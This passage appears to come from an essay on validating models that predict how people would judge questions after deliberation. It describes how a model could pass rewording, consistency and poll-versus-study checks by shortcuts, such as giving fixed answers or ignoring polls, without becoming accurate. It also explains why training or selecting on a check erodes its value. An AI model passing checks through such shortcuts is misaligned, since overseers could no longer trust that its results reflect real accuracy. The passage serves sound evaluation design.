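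How quickly a check loses its value depends on the easiest way to pass it. A model can pass a rewording test by giving the same answer every time, and it can pass most consistency checks by reporting present opinion. The test with the poll and the traffic study is harder to pass by accident, but a model trained on many examples of it could pass without predicting how people weigh evidence, by learning to ignore any poll in the prompt and shift its estimate toward the findings of any study. Predicting the results of new deliberative polls is the hardest check to fake, because the easiest reliable way to pass it is to become good at predicting deliberation, at least deliberation that lasts a weekend.

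Developers can preserve a check by not training on it and not using it to choose between versions of a model, since choosing that way has the same effect as training, only more slowly. In the example, if a second check still has its original pass rates of 95 percent for accurate estimators and 40 percent for inaccurate ones, and an inaccurate estimator's chance of passing it doesn't depend on whether it learned to pass the first, then an estimator that passed both would have about a 58 percent chance of being accurate, compared with 37 percent after the first check alone. Outside testers can more easily keep such checks secret than the developers whose models have to pass them.
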